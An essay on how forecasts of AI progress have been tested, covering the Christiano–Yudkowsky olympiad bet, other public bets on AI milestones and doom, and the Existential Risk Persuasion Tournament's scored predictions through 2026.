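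Christiano, in turn, complained that Yudkowsky kept saying people who reason from trends are taken by surprise, yet wouldn't name a surprise in advance. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything and let Yudkowsky choose the topic. Yudkowsky answered that he would also extrapolate trends for the next few years, and that his theory made strong predictions only about the end. He was willing to call himself ignorant, but he couldn't claim a better record while making the same near-term forecasts as Christiano. They eventually bet on the mathematics olympiad.

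Short of that, they named some signs that would favour one of them. Both agreed that vast spending would fit Christiano's view better, and Yudkowsky said it would start to count against his own at about $50 billion for a single project. Christiano said he would worry about his view if AI looked very capable but added little economic value, or if, a few years on, one clever idea improved results more than a fourfold increase in computing power. He conceded that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, had improved translation as much as a ten- to hundredfold increase in computing power would have, and counted that against his view.

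### The record to late 2026

The best single measure of smoothness is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by putting models' scores on many tests onto one scale. The highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the top score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. From GPT-5 to Astra, it grew at about 16 points a year. Growth has sped up once, at about the time companies began training models to reason at length, and has been fairly steady since. This pattern fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's, although a new training method did change the rate of growth.

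Scores on individual tests have risen much less smoothly. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve, the best model scored about 0.5% in the spring of 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. By late July the best score was 30%, and in September Astra reached 63% under the same standard conditions. Christiano had warned in 2021 that scores on hard tests would stay flat while every problem was out of reach and then climb quickly. Yudkowsky had predicted that the time AI takes to go from barely managing a task to outdoing the best people would keep shrinking. Scores like these fit both predictions, so they don't help much in choosing between them.

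No project has pulled far ahead of its rivals, which fits Hanson's and Christiano's expectation that leads would be short. Astra began rolling out on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. By the end of the month Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ranked Opus 5.5 first on its index. Spending has also followed Christiano's forecast. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital investment for the year, though this pays for many models and much else.

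Companies now have evidence about feedback from their own laboratories. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This estimate calls for caution because Anthropic's own models made the ratings. People still supervised the work, and Epoch's index shows no sudden acceleration over those months.

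That is weaker evidence against a fast takeoff than it looks. Suppose AI did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. Research would then go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, which would barely show in an annual trend. If AI did 90% of the work, research would go 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. A company could therefore see years of smooth progress and get most of the speed-up near the end. How sudden that speed-up is depends on how quickly AI takes over the last few tasks, and on f. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests that AI took over the early tasks quickly, but they may have been the easy ones.

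World output was still growing by about 3% a year, far short of the four-year doubling that Christiano uses as his yardstick. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that a machine proof of a great open problem before any boom in growth would fit his expectations better than Christiano's. The manuscripts support Yudkowsky only mildly, because his example, the Riemann hypothesis, is still unproved and Christiano had put the chance of that order of events at one in three. AI companies' revenues favour Christiano, since they show customers paying heavily for systems well short of AGI.

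All three men missed large parts of what happened. Hanson had called it pure fantasy that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right general design, but developers have come much closer to that than to a hand-built store of facts like Cyc. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he wouldn't be terribly surprised if GPT-4 did better on tests without seeming much smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman correctly expected people's impressions to keep pace with test scores, as they had before.

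Christiano was right about the shape of progress but wrong about much of its speed. In late 2021 he thought that, over the next five years, known methods would produce "crappy versions" of AI that proves theorems and automates research. He gave perhaps a 10% chance to a system that was clearly on course to improve itself, if slowly. In September 2026, with the five years nearly up, OpenAI announced that it had a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, though people still choose the goals and often have to step in.

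He also guessed that income from AI coding tools might start below $10 million a year and double annually, reaching about $320 million after five doublings. In August 2026 Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic, whose models programmers use heavily, was taking in more than $65 billion a year. Even if coding were a small part of that, his guess would be far too low.

Christiano's confidence in competition proved wrong more directly in the case of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. He expected rivals to push down its high prices and its shares to lag behind those of other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky remarked that Nvidia's tenfold markup didn't seem to fit Christiano's view of the world, but he declined to make a prediction himself. Nvidia kept a large lead for years in a crowded, well-funded industry, and Fortune reported that it sold $89 billion worth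 of data-centre products in the quarter to July 2026.

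## Public bets and how they were settled

After arguing about AI takeoff for several days in 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky found one question on which their probabilities differed. The question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. The IMO is a yearly contest in which school students write proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours.

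### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

Christiano first put the chance below 4%. He planned to forecast theorem proving by extending the scores of existing programs in roughly straight lines, though he admitted that nobody could extend such short trends very far. Yudkowsky suspected that theorem provers lacked one key technique, as Go programs had before AlphaGo, and that big results might come quickly once somebody found it. When a reader mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus gave about 8%, Yudkowsky doubled that to at least 16%.

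Christiano then reviewed the ten exams from 2011 to 2020 to judge which ones a very good theorem prover might win gold on. He could imagine it in two of those years, thought it tough but possible in four, and thought it unlikely in the other four. He raised his probability of an AI winning gold to 8%, because four solved problems had been enough for gold more often than he remembered and because an AI would get four attempts, one of which might fall in an easy year. He kept 4% for the stricter claim that an AI would solve the hardest problem on the paper.

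The following February, Christiano (2022) wrote down the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Developers had to build the AI before the exam, and it had to keep to the time limits. "Hardest problem" normally meant problem 6, but it meant problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (problems about counting and arrangement). Christiano thought combinatorics was especially difficult for machines.

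The two men staked no money. Instead, Christiano said that if an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%. He would also suspect that his forecasts in general were too narrow. If an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, he would change his views somewhat less. A silver or bronze medal, which he thought about 20% likely, would not change them.

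In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points, enough for silver and one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took longer than the contest allows. The systems solved problem 6, but under Christiano's rule the bet depended on problem 3, because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. They failed problem 3, so this result did not win Yudkowsky the bet.

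On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six problems, and two days later Google announced the same result for a version of its Gemini model. Each scored 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold. The contest's own coordinators graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI relied on three former medallists. A reader of Christiano's post had opened a market on the question at Manifold, a site where people bet play money. It paid out on "yes" after Christiano confirmed the result, which meant that Yudkowsky had won.

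Neither model solved problem 6, which was combinatorics, so the stricter event didn't happen. This didn't count in Christiano's favor against Yudkowsky, who hadn't given a probability for it. The best forecast may have come from a former silver medallist, who commented on Christiano's post in 2022 that his two probabilities were much too close together. The commenter said that some years have so many routine problems that a program might score 35 without being remotely able to solve a combinatorics problem 6. That matches the 2025 result, except that he had in mind a program built from special-purpose solvers, and the models that won were general ones writing proofs in English.

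### One bit

A common way to score two forecasters against each other is to divide the probabilities they gave to what happened and take the logarithm to base two. The unit is a bit, and one bit means that one forecaster gave the outcome twice the probability the other did. The olympiad bet could end in two ways:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08), which is 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), which is about 0.13 bits.

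The payoffs differ because you learn more when an unlikely event happens than when it doesn't. Christiano would have needed to win about eight such bets to gain what Yudkowsky gained from one.

Yudkowsky therefore has one bit of evidence in his favor, so someone who had trusted the two men equally and had no other evidence would now trust him twice as much as Christiano. Christiano put that rule in his post, but a reader objected that it was far too strong because neither man had spent much effort on the question. The reader would have moved from even odds to about 1.05 to 1. Christiano agreed that the rule was unreasonable as advice and moved it to a footnote.

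The bet was unlikely to settle much. If Christiano's 8% was right, the expected evidence in his favor was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, the expected evidence in his favor was about 0.05 bits. At that rate, it would take about 65 to 80 independent bets like this to show, at odds of ten to one, which of them was the better forecaster.

Christiano had realized that Yudkowsky might want more than one bit of credit and urged him to name a higher number in advance. Another reader gave 30%. A forecast of 30% would have gained 1.9 bits on Christiano's if there was a gold and lost 0.4 bits if there wasn't. Yudkowsky stayed at 16%, even though he had first offered it as a minimum.

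Many people had given higher odds than Yudkowsky. One commenter thought that most people working in deep learning would go above 16%, which made Christiano uneasy because he wanted Yudkowsky's view to be the unusual one. On Manifold, where early prices were erratic, one trader pushed the probability down from 58% to 40% and considered that a bargain. Superforecasters asked later that year gave gold a lower chance than either Christiano or Yudkowsky had. In early 2023, another LessWrong user bet $500 at even odds on gold by 2026 against Michael Vassar, a former president of Yudkowsky's institute, and won. The winner later explained that he had expected a language model to guide a search, much as AlphaZero's network does in chess. DeepMind's 2024 system resembled this, but the models that won gold in 2025 wrote ordinary proofs.

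### A weak test of two methods

Before the result, Christiano said the bet would reveal little about the larger dispute. Theorem proving had "~no trend to extrapolate", so it couldn't test trend extrapolation. Few people had invested in it, so it couldn't test his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. It also had little economic value, and he and Yudkowsky were both hopeful about similar methods for it. He called the bet a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

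It is also hard to credit either method because both men mixed the two. Christiano used a reference class of ten past exams, but sorted them by his own judgment of what is easy for machines. Yudkowsky had a causal hunch, but got his number by doubling other people's forecast.

Luck also played a part. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, on a scale that goes up to 50. An IMO exam usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 the first five problems were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the last was rated 50. Since 2000, only one other exam had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems were rated 50. In May, two months before the contest, a Google model had solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad. Solving the five easier problems therefore required no clear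 advance in ability, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved.

Epoch AI did credit the models with reliability, since each had one attempt at every problem and made no logical errors in five proofs. The argument about luck applies less to the bet. It explains why the medal gave little new information to someone who had followed AI closely that spring, but Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts in 2021, and Christiano's 8% already included the chance of an easy paper.

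Another forecast he made in 2021 is stronger evidence against him than the medal, and it depends much less on luck with a single exam. He guessed, with hardly any thought, that in five years automatic solvers would manage about 10% of the problems on the olympiad's shortlist, excluding geometry and a type of inequality that is easy for machines. In 2025 the models solved four of the five non-geometry problems on the actual exam. The exam isn't the shortlist, but the gap is large. Yudkowsky gave no comparable figure, so this doesn't improve his record.

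Christiano's promised updates also meant much less by the time they were due. By July 2025, many forecasters already gave transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving by about 2029, let alone 2040. One reader commented on the settled bet that they had lost track of which models of AI had led to the disagreement.

### Seven milestones

A bigger offer followed in April 2022, after a LessWrong user wrote that there was a better than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous abilities within three to seven years, and urged the leaders of the effective altruism movement to warn people. In response, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones would be reached by 1 January 2026, at even odds, or by 1 January 2030, at three to one in their own favour.

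Two people accepted. One, who posts as Tomás B., put up $500 against their $500 for 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against their $500 for 2030. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December of that year, long before either deadline. Barnett also went back over the milestones and wrote what he now thought of each one:

| Milestone | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| More than 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge | Scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years, and guessing gets 25% |
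| A training run that uses 10³⁰ FLOP or would cost $1 billion to rent | The usual doubling every six months would get there in 3.5 more years |
| More than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| More than 80% on the hardest part of APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass its checks |
| An olympiad gold, on Christiano's terms | Christiano may have exaggerated how hard this is |
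| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away without breakages, at about human speed | Probably right to bet against this one |
| Tesla's self-driving software making fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than this in a lifetime, so the bar was lower than it sounded |

Barnett first became worried in June 2022, when a Google model scored over 50% on the MATH test. The previous record, 6.9%, came from a fine-tuned GPT-2, a much smaller model, and the researchers who set it hadn't fine-tuned anything larger. Barnett had relied on the test creators' description of its difficulty. When he read the problems himself, he found many that an ordinary calculator program could solve. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030.

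Although Barnett and Besiroglu were the sceptics, they lost partly because they ignored the outside view. Anyone who extended the trends in MMLU scores and computing power would have expected both milestones to be reached around the deadlines. The two men judged each task by how hard it sounded and didn't look closely at the tests. They would have lost on the original date too, because by the end of 2025 AI had won olympiad gold and language models had passed 90% on MATH.

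The bet was also a poor way to express their disagreement with the alarming post, as one commenter pointed out at the time. Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500, so he needed to be more than 75% sure that at least two milestones would be reached by 2030. The post had claimed only a 30% chance of something much more drastic, so someone could consistently accept the post and refuse the bet. Barnett himself thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet and took it because the odds were good.

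He answered that the milestones should be very easy for anything close to AGI, so anyone who expected AGI that soon ought to be confident about them. He said he would be baffled if AGI were imminent while cars still couldn't drive themselves and robots couldn't wash dishes. The person who wrote the alarming post replied with a causal story in which an AI might become extremely good at writing software, including the software for its own successors, while remaining bad at video and physical control. The two sides disagreed about which abilities come first, and none of the agreed milestones tested that.

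Another reader told Barnett that, having lost, he should now accept the post's forecast of three to seven years. He declined, because he had always expected a long gap between AI that does well on tests and AI that remakes the economy, and he thought regulation or war might widen it. He still moved his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for a radical transformation of human life from about 2070 to 2047.

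### Betting on the end of the world

In 2017, Yudkowsky and Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, bet on whether AI would end the world by 1 January 2030. Because Yudkowsky couldn't collect if AI killed everyone, Caplan paid him $100 up front. If AI hasn't ended the world by that date, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. The bet is still open.

The deal works like a loan to Yudkowsky, at about 5.5% a year above inflation, that he doesn't expect to repay. What it implies about his beliefs depends on the interest rate he could have got elsewhere. If he could borrow at 2% above inflation, $100 would cost him about $129 by 2030, so the bet was worth taking only if he thought the world had at least a 35% chance of ending by then. If he could borrow at 5% above inflation, a 6% chance was enough. He may not have cared about the interest at these stakes.

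A larger bet of this kind, announced in 2024 under the title *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, is also still open because its deadline is the end of 2027. Colbourn wanted the money immediately for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, and has to pay back twice as much if people survive. A critic told him that he would do better to give PauseAI the money he was setting aside for the repayment. Asked whether he could find a cheaper loan, Colbourn said he could only borrow against cryptocurrency, at about 10% a year, and that the rate could rise.

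Other offers leave out the advance payment, so the pessimist loses either way. An EA Forum user offered to pay $10,000 if a Metaculus question about superintelligent AI resolved by the end of 2028 and to collect $10,000 if it didn't. A reader who feared such an AI replied that he would probably be dead if he won and would have to pay if he lost.

A few people bet at unfavorable odds to make a point. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a machine learning engineer who had left industry to work on AI safety offered Burja, an analyst, $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years. The engineer needed about a 91% chance of winning to break even. Burja had said on a podcast that AGI was perhaps 20 to 50 years away. The engineer said he couldn't afford a large stake because he had already given up a well-paid job over the same belief. Leaving that job was a much bigger bet than any of the others,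 though it had no agreed opponent or settlement date.

### Why there are so few bets

Most disagreements about AI never became bets, even between people who were keen to make them. Christiano and Yudkowsky expected much the same from the next few years. When Christiano pressed for predictions, Yudkowsky named three things that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own:

- good but not exceptional programmers earning $10 million a year
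- the world economy doubling in four years before the world ends
- somebody spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model

Christiano didn't expect the first, and he expected the third only after the danger had passed or killed everyone. He was willing to bet on the second, but he could hardly write fair terms, because Yudkowsky could win only when the end was so close that four more years of growth had become impossible. That might happen if output jumped by 50% in a year after ordinary growth the year before, and Yudkowsky would then have little time to use his winnings. Christiano also suggested betting on a smaller version of the third, training runs costing $1 billion, which he thought he considered much more likely than Yudkowsky did. They didn't agree on terms for that either.

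Christiano also proposed scoring a batch of small disagreements instead of looking for one large one. If he gave each of five startling developments a 5% chance, Yudkowsky gave each 20%, and none happened, Christiano would gain 5 × log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.80), or about 1.2 bits. If one happened, he would lose about one bit overall. This method suits a disagreement between someone who thinks surprises are common and someone who thinks they are rare. But they still had to name the developments beforehand, and Yudkowsky held that nobody can list the surprises.

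Wording is another obstacle. Barnett and Besiroglu needed a long table of rules for their seven milestones, including how to settle disputes over the cost of a training run and how fast people unload a dishwasher. Barnett still found mistakes later, including one in his adjustment for inflation, and said that writing a good bet about AI is really hard. Many readers who talked about short timelines hadn't taken his offer, and one of them wondered whether this revealed what they really believed. Barnett thought most hadn't noticed how easy the tests were.

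Christiano gave some personal reasons for being wary of betting in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Anyone who makes a bet quickly knows they have probably missed some objections. People are also more likely to hold a lost bet against someone than to praise a win. A person who accepts your offer may also know something you don't.

### The quarrel over Yudkowsky's record

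In the essay that drew those comments, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) accused Yudkowsky of avoiding this kind of test. Jotto999 compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession without giving a date, then takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argued that a real record needs forecasts made in advance, with probabilities, about events defined clearly enough that everyone can agree whether they happened. It also needs enough forecasts to rule out luck.

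The quarrel started in April 2022, when Metaculus forecasters brought forward their date for a weak form of general AI by about five years and Yudkowsky remarked that people kept updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions". The principle behind the remark is sound. If you know that you will shorten your forecast next year, you should shorten it now, so a good forecaster's changes shouldn't all go in the same direction. But Yudkowsky had no forecasts on the site to compare with theirs. He had explained that he thought naming particular years was harmful, because the numbers he put into words might be worse than his intuitions and because talk of timelines can damage people's mental health. Jotto999 answered that forecasters get better at numbers with practice, and that withholding timelines did little to protect people's mental health when Yudkowsky regularly told them they were doomed.

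Yudkowsky replied that he had made a successful prediction. In April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years, implying that its date would move earlier again, and in May it did, by about as much as before. Eli Tyre, another reader, pointed out that if the forecast hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would have forgotten it. A third reader thought the forecast was likely to drop by five years at some point in three years, whatever the forecasters knew, because it fluctuates. Metaculus's date for general AI then moved from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, and later back down to 2038.

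Kokotajlo shared Yudkowsky's low opinion of those forecasts and defended part of his case. Metaculus had moved in May because of Gato, a DeepMind system that could chat, play video games and control a robot arm. Kokotajlo thought forecasters should have expected Gato, because all its components had already been published. He considered his own AGI forecasts better than the site's, but wouldn't claim a great track record. He thought outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky. He also found Yudkowsky's tone obnoxious. His main objection was that Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied".

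One Metaculus forecaster explained that he had doubted anyone would bother to combine language and game playing in one system, which the question required. When Gato did it, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. So at least part of the sudden update came from the wording of the question and guesses about what researchers would find interesting, and had little to do with how fast AI was improving.

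Yudkowsky's record was thin, but there was more of it than *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* first suggested. A registry of bets listed two he had lost, one at even odds and one at odds of 1 to 20, and none he had won. He had also bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year. The essay credits him for betting with Caplan and Christiano, and he has since had the kind of win it calls for, on the olympiad.

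Yudkowsky's defenders argued instead that the critics had misunderstood what he claimed to know. He claimed to know roughly where AI was heading but not the route, just as it may be easier to predict that people will reach the Moon than to say what rockets will do in five years. They thought Christiano should list what would happen, since he expected a smooth and predictable route. Yudkowsky was prepared to bet against the list as a whole and had spent hours looking for terms. A critic who had also failed to arrange a bet, with a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that anyone can appear to try, and that a theory that rules out nothing in the near future doesn't justify much confidence about the eventual outcome.

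A theory about where AI ends up doesn't have to predict next year's test scores, but if it doesn't, those scores can't count as evidence for it. Yudkowsky could fairly decline to bet on intermediate progress, but he couldn't then fairly mock people whose forecasts of that progress were being scored.

The same thread contains a small example of what the critics wanted. Christiano said that AI projects had become much too large for Yudkowsky's old picture of a small team racing ahead of the world. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that about ten people could still match the leaders, as OpenAI's early teams had, and promised to look for a way to test this. Ten months later OpenAI published the credits for GPT-4, and a reader counted 290 names. Habryka agreed that this was evidence against him, but said he had also expected to see large teams. He and Christiano had never agreed on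 a number, so there was no clear way to measure how wrong he had been.

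## Forecasting tournaments on AI questions

A tournament can ask whole groups dozens of questions chosen before anyone knows the answers, whereas a bet is usually between two people on one question and can be decided by a single easy exam. The closest thing to a contest between base rates and specialist knowledge of AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Tetlock is the institute's chief scientist, and Narayanan and Kapoor had this tournament in mind when they called estimates of extinction risk unreliable.

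### Four months of argument

The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, whose successes had mostly been on short-range political and economic questions, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The institute then mixed the two groups so that each had to face the other's arguments, and finally every team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants wrote more than five million words, and they could win money for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

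According to Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten, the experts had the knowledge and the superforecasters had the skill. The plan was for them to converge on good estimates by talking, but they didn't. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts. In these forecasts, a "catastrophe" kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

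| Caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups had a base rate for extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, and both put the chance by 2100 at about 0.004%. Karger took this agreement as a sign that the experts weren't simply gloomier about everything.

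Nobody has such a base rate for AI, and the two sides drew on different evidence. In their debate summaries, some teams cited the poor record of earlier AI forecasts. One mentioned Kurzweil's bold claims about AGI, and another reported that two members gave little weight to Yudkowsky because of his past predictions. Some members of a third team thought extinction very unlikely on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate", though the team's summary doesn't name the reference class. People with higher estimates mostly described mechanisms, such as an AI that improves itself and then designs a pathogen.

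The sceptics also reasoned from causes. They asked why an AI would bother to hunt down uncontacted tribes or the two million people who live in the Sahara, when 5,000 survivors would be enough to prevent extinction as the question defined it.

Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains little of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked people to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, so the experts' figure went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. The groups differed more about what AI would do to the world. Experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 or 3%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing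 "Forecasting Existential Risks"* thought that the two groups mostly disagreed about whether to take the inside or the outside view on AI.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions, and did this more on questions about the distant future, where a score would not soon show they were wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the far future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

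Participants who commented on the announcement gave more ordinary explanations for the failure to agree. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time they had mostly forgotten their reasoning. Teams had about a dozen members, mostly with anonymous usernames, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Under those conditions, the failure to agree is weak evidence that either side's arguments were bad.

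The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people for accuracy, so it used reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters more the closer they come to predicting other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower risks. The median forecast for extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, who numbered five. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters did better mainly by predicting one another, and that they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. Predicting a group's answers well is some evidence of understanding its arguments, but it doesn't show that the group is right.

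Estimates of probabilities this small may also depend on the format of the question. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An employee expected a weaker effect on people used to probabilities, but the institute hadn't tested such people.

### Four surprises about AI

The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes. QuALITY tests a system's understanding of long passages. The last column shows how many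 bits of evidence each outcome provides for the experts over the superforecasters.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. All four outcomes happened, but the experts had given them an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters only 9.7%. The experts were more accurate on every question, though their 8.6% for the olympiad was almost the same as Christiano's 8%, so they would have lost that bet too.

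The bits add up to 6, which would take someone who trusted the two groups equally to odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. That sum assumes the four questions were independent, but they were close to being a single question about how fast language models would improve. Counting them as one event, to which the experts gave a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, gives odds of about 2.5 to 1. The right odds are somewhere between these two figures, probably nearer the lower one.

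How plausible luck is as an explanation depends on the same assumption. If the superforecasters' probabilities were right and the questions were independent, all four outcomes would happen together about 3 times in 100,000. If the outcomes were instead as strongly correlated as possible, the chance would be 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. That is still small, but any group of forecasters should expect a result that unlikely now and then.

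On climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had again expected more change than the superforecasters, but this time their forecasts were less accurate.

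Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Neither group beat a rule that assumes no change or one that continues the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual and perhaps a little better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The institute explains that simple rules are hard to beat on rare events that don't happen and quantities that move slowly, which many of the questions concerned.

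### Which base rate, and whose knowledge

A test score belongs to several reference classes. Assuming that little will change works for most questions about treaties and borders, but it fails for a test on which scores are climbing. Some teams cited failed predictions of AGI, but those concerned the date of a distant goal and are little help in forecasting next year's result on MATH.

A closer reference class was already available in recent forecasts of the same kind of test. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had commissioned forecasts of AI benchmarks from professional forecasters on the site Hypermind. They expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be about 13% by mid-2022, and it was 50%. One team in the persuasion tournament did notice that AI was often ahead of expert predictions in particular fields. Forecasters who started from that pattern would have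 raised their estimates, though at the time only a few tests supported it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews Steinhardt's experiment through 2023. Metaculus forecasters and Steinhardt, who drew on his knowledge of machine learning, were the best calibrated, while the Hypermind superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. If their only mistake had been a bad starting point, the first year's results should have corrected it, so ignorance of the field probably played a part. However, Metaculus is open to anyone, and its forecasters did as well as Steinhardt, a professor of the subject.

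Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament also underestimated how much training spending and chip prices would change, though both had long public records. They expected developers to spend $35 million on the largest training run by 2024, a figure that was already wrong when *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* appeared. The summary also compares their forecasts with the inputs to Cotra's model. They expected training spending to grow and chip prices to fall more slowly than she did, and using their numbers in her model moves its median from 2050 to about 2090. Her price forecast was also wrong, but it was closer, and the actual price fell outside the superforecasters' 90% range.

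The climate results suggest another explanation, that specialists expect their own field to advance quickly, whatever the field. If so, the AI experts did better partly because their field happened to be about to speed up, while the same tendency made specialists' forecasts about hydrogen worse. Two technologies are too few to distinguish this tendency from real knowledge of how AI works.

The experts weren't a random sample of specialists. About 42% had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the tournament was partly a contest between members of that movement and everyone else. Unlike the Good Judgment Project, which assigned methods through its training modules, the institute let participants choose their own, so superforecasters could build causal models of AI and experts could extrapolate from trends.

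### Short-range scores and long-range risk

The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the first 38 questions to resolve, then compared their views on each long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who had done well on those questions were no more or less worried about AI than people who had done badly, so short-range accuracy could not be used to choose between conflicting estimates for 2100.

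This may be because few of the 38 questions concerned AI, so a participant's score depends mostly on other topics. Predicting a test score may also require different knowledge from predicting whether people will lose control of AI. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would favor the experts by about 3.2 bits, while a "no" would favor the superforecasters by only about 0.12 bits.

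### The panel in 2025 and 2026

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders have warned about. They also found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from individual experts' uncertainty about their own answers, and about half from disagreement among them.

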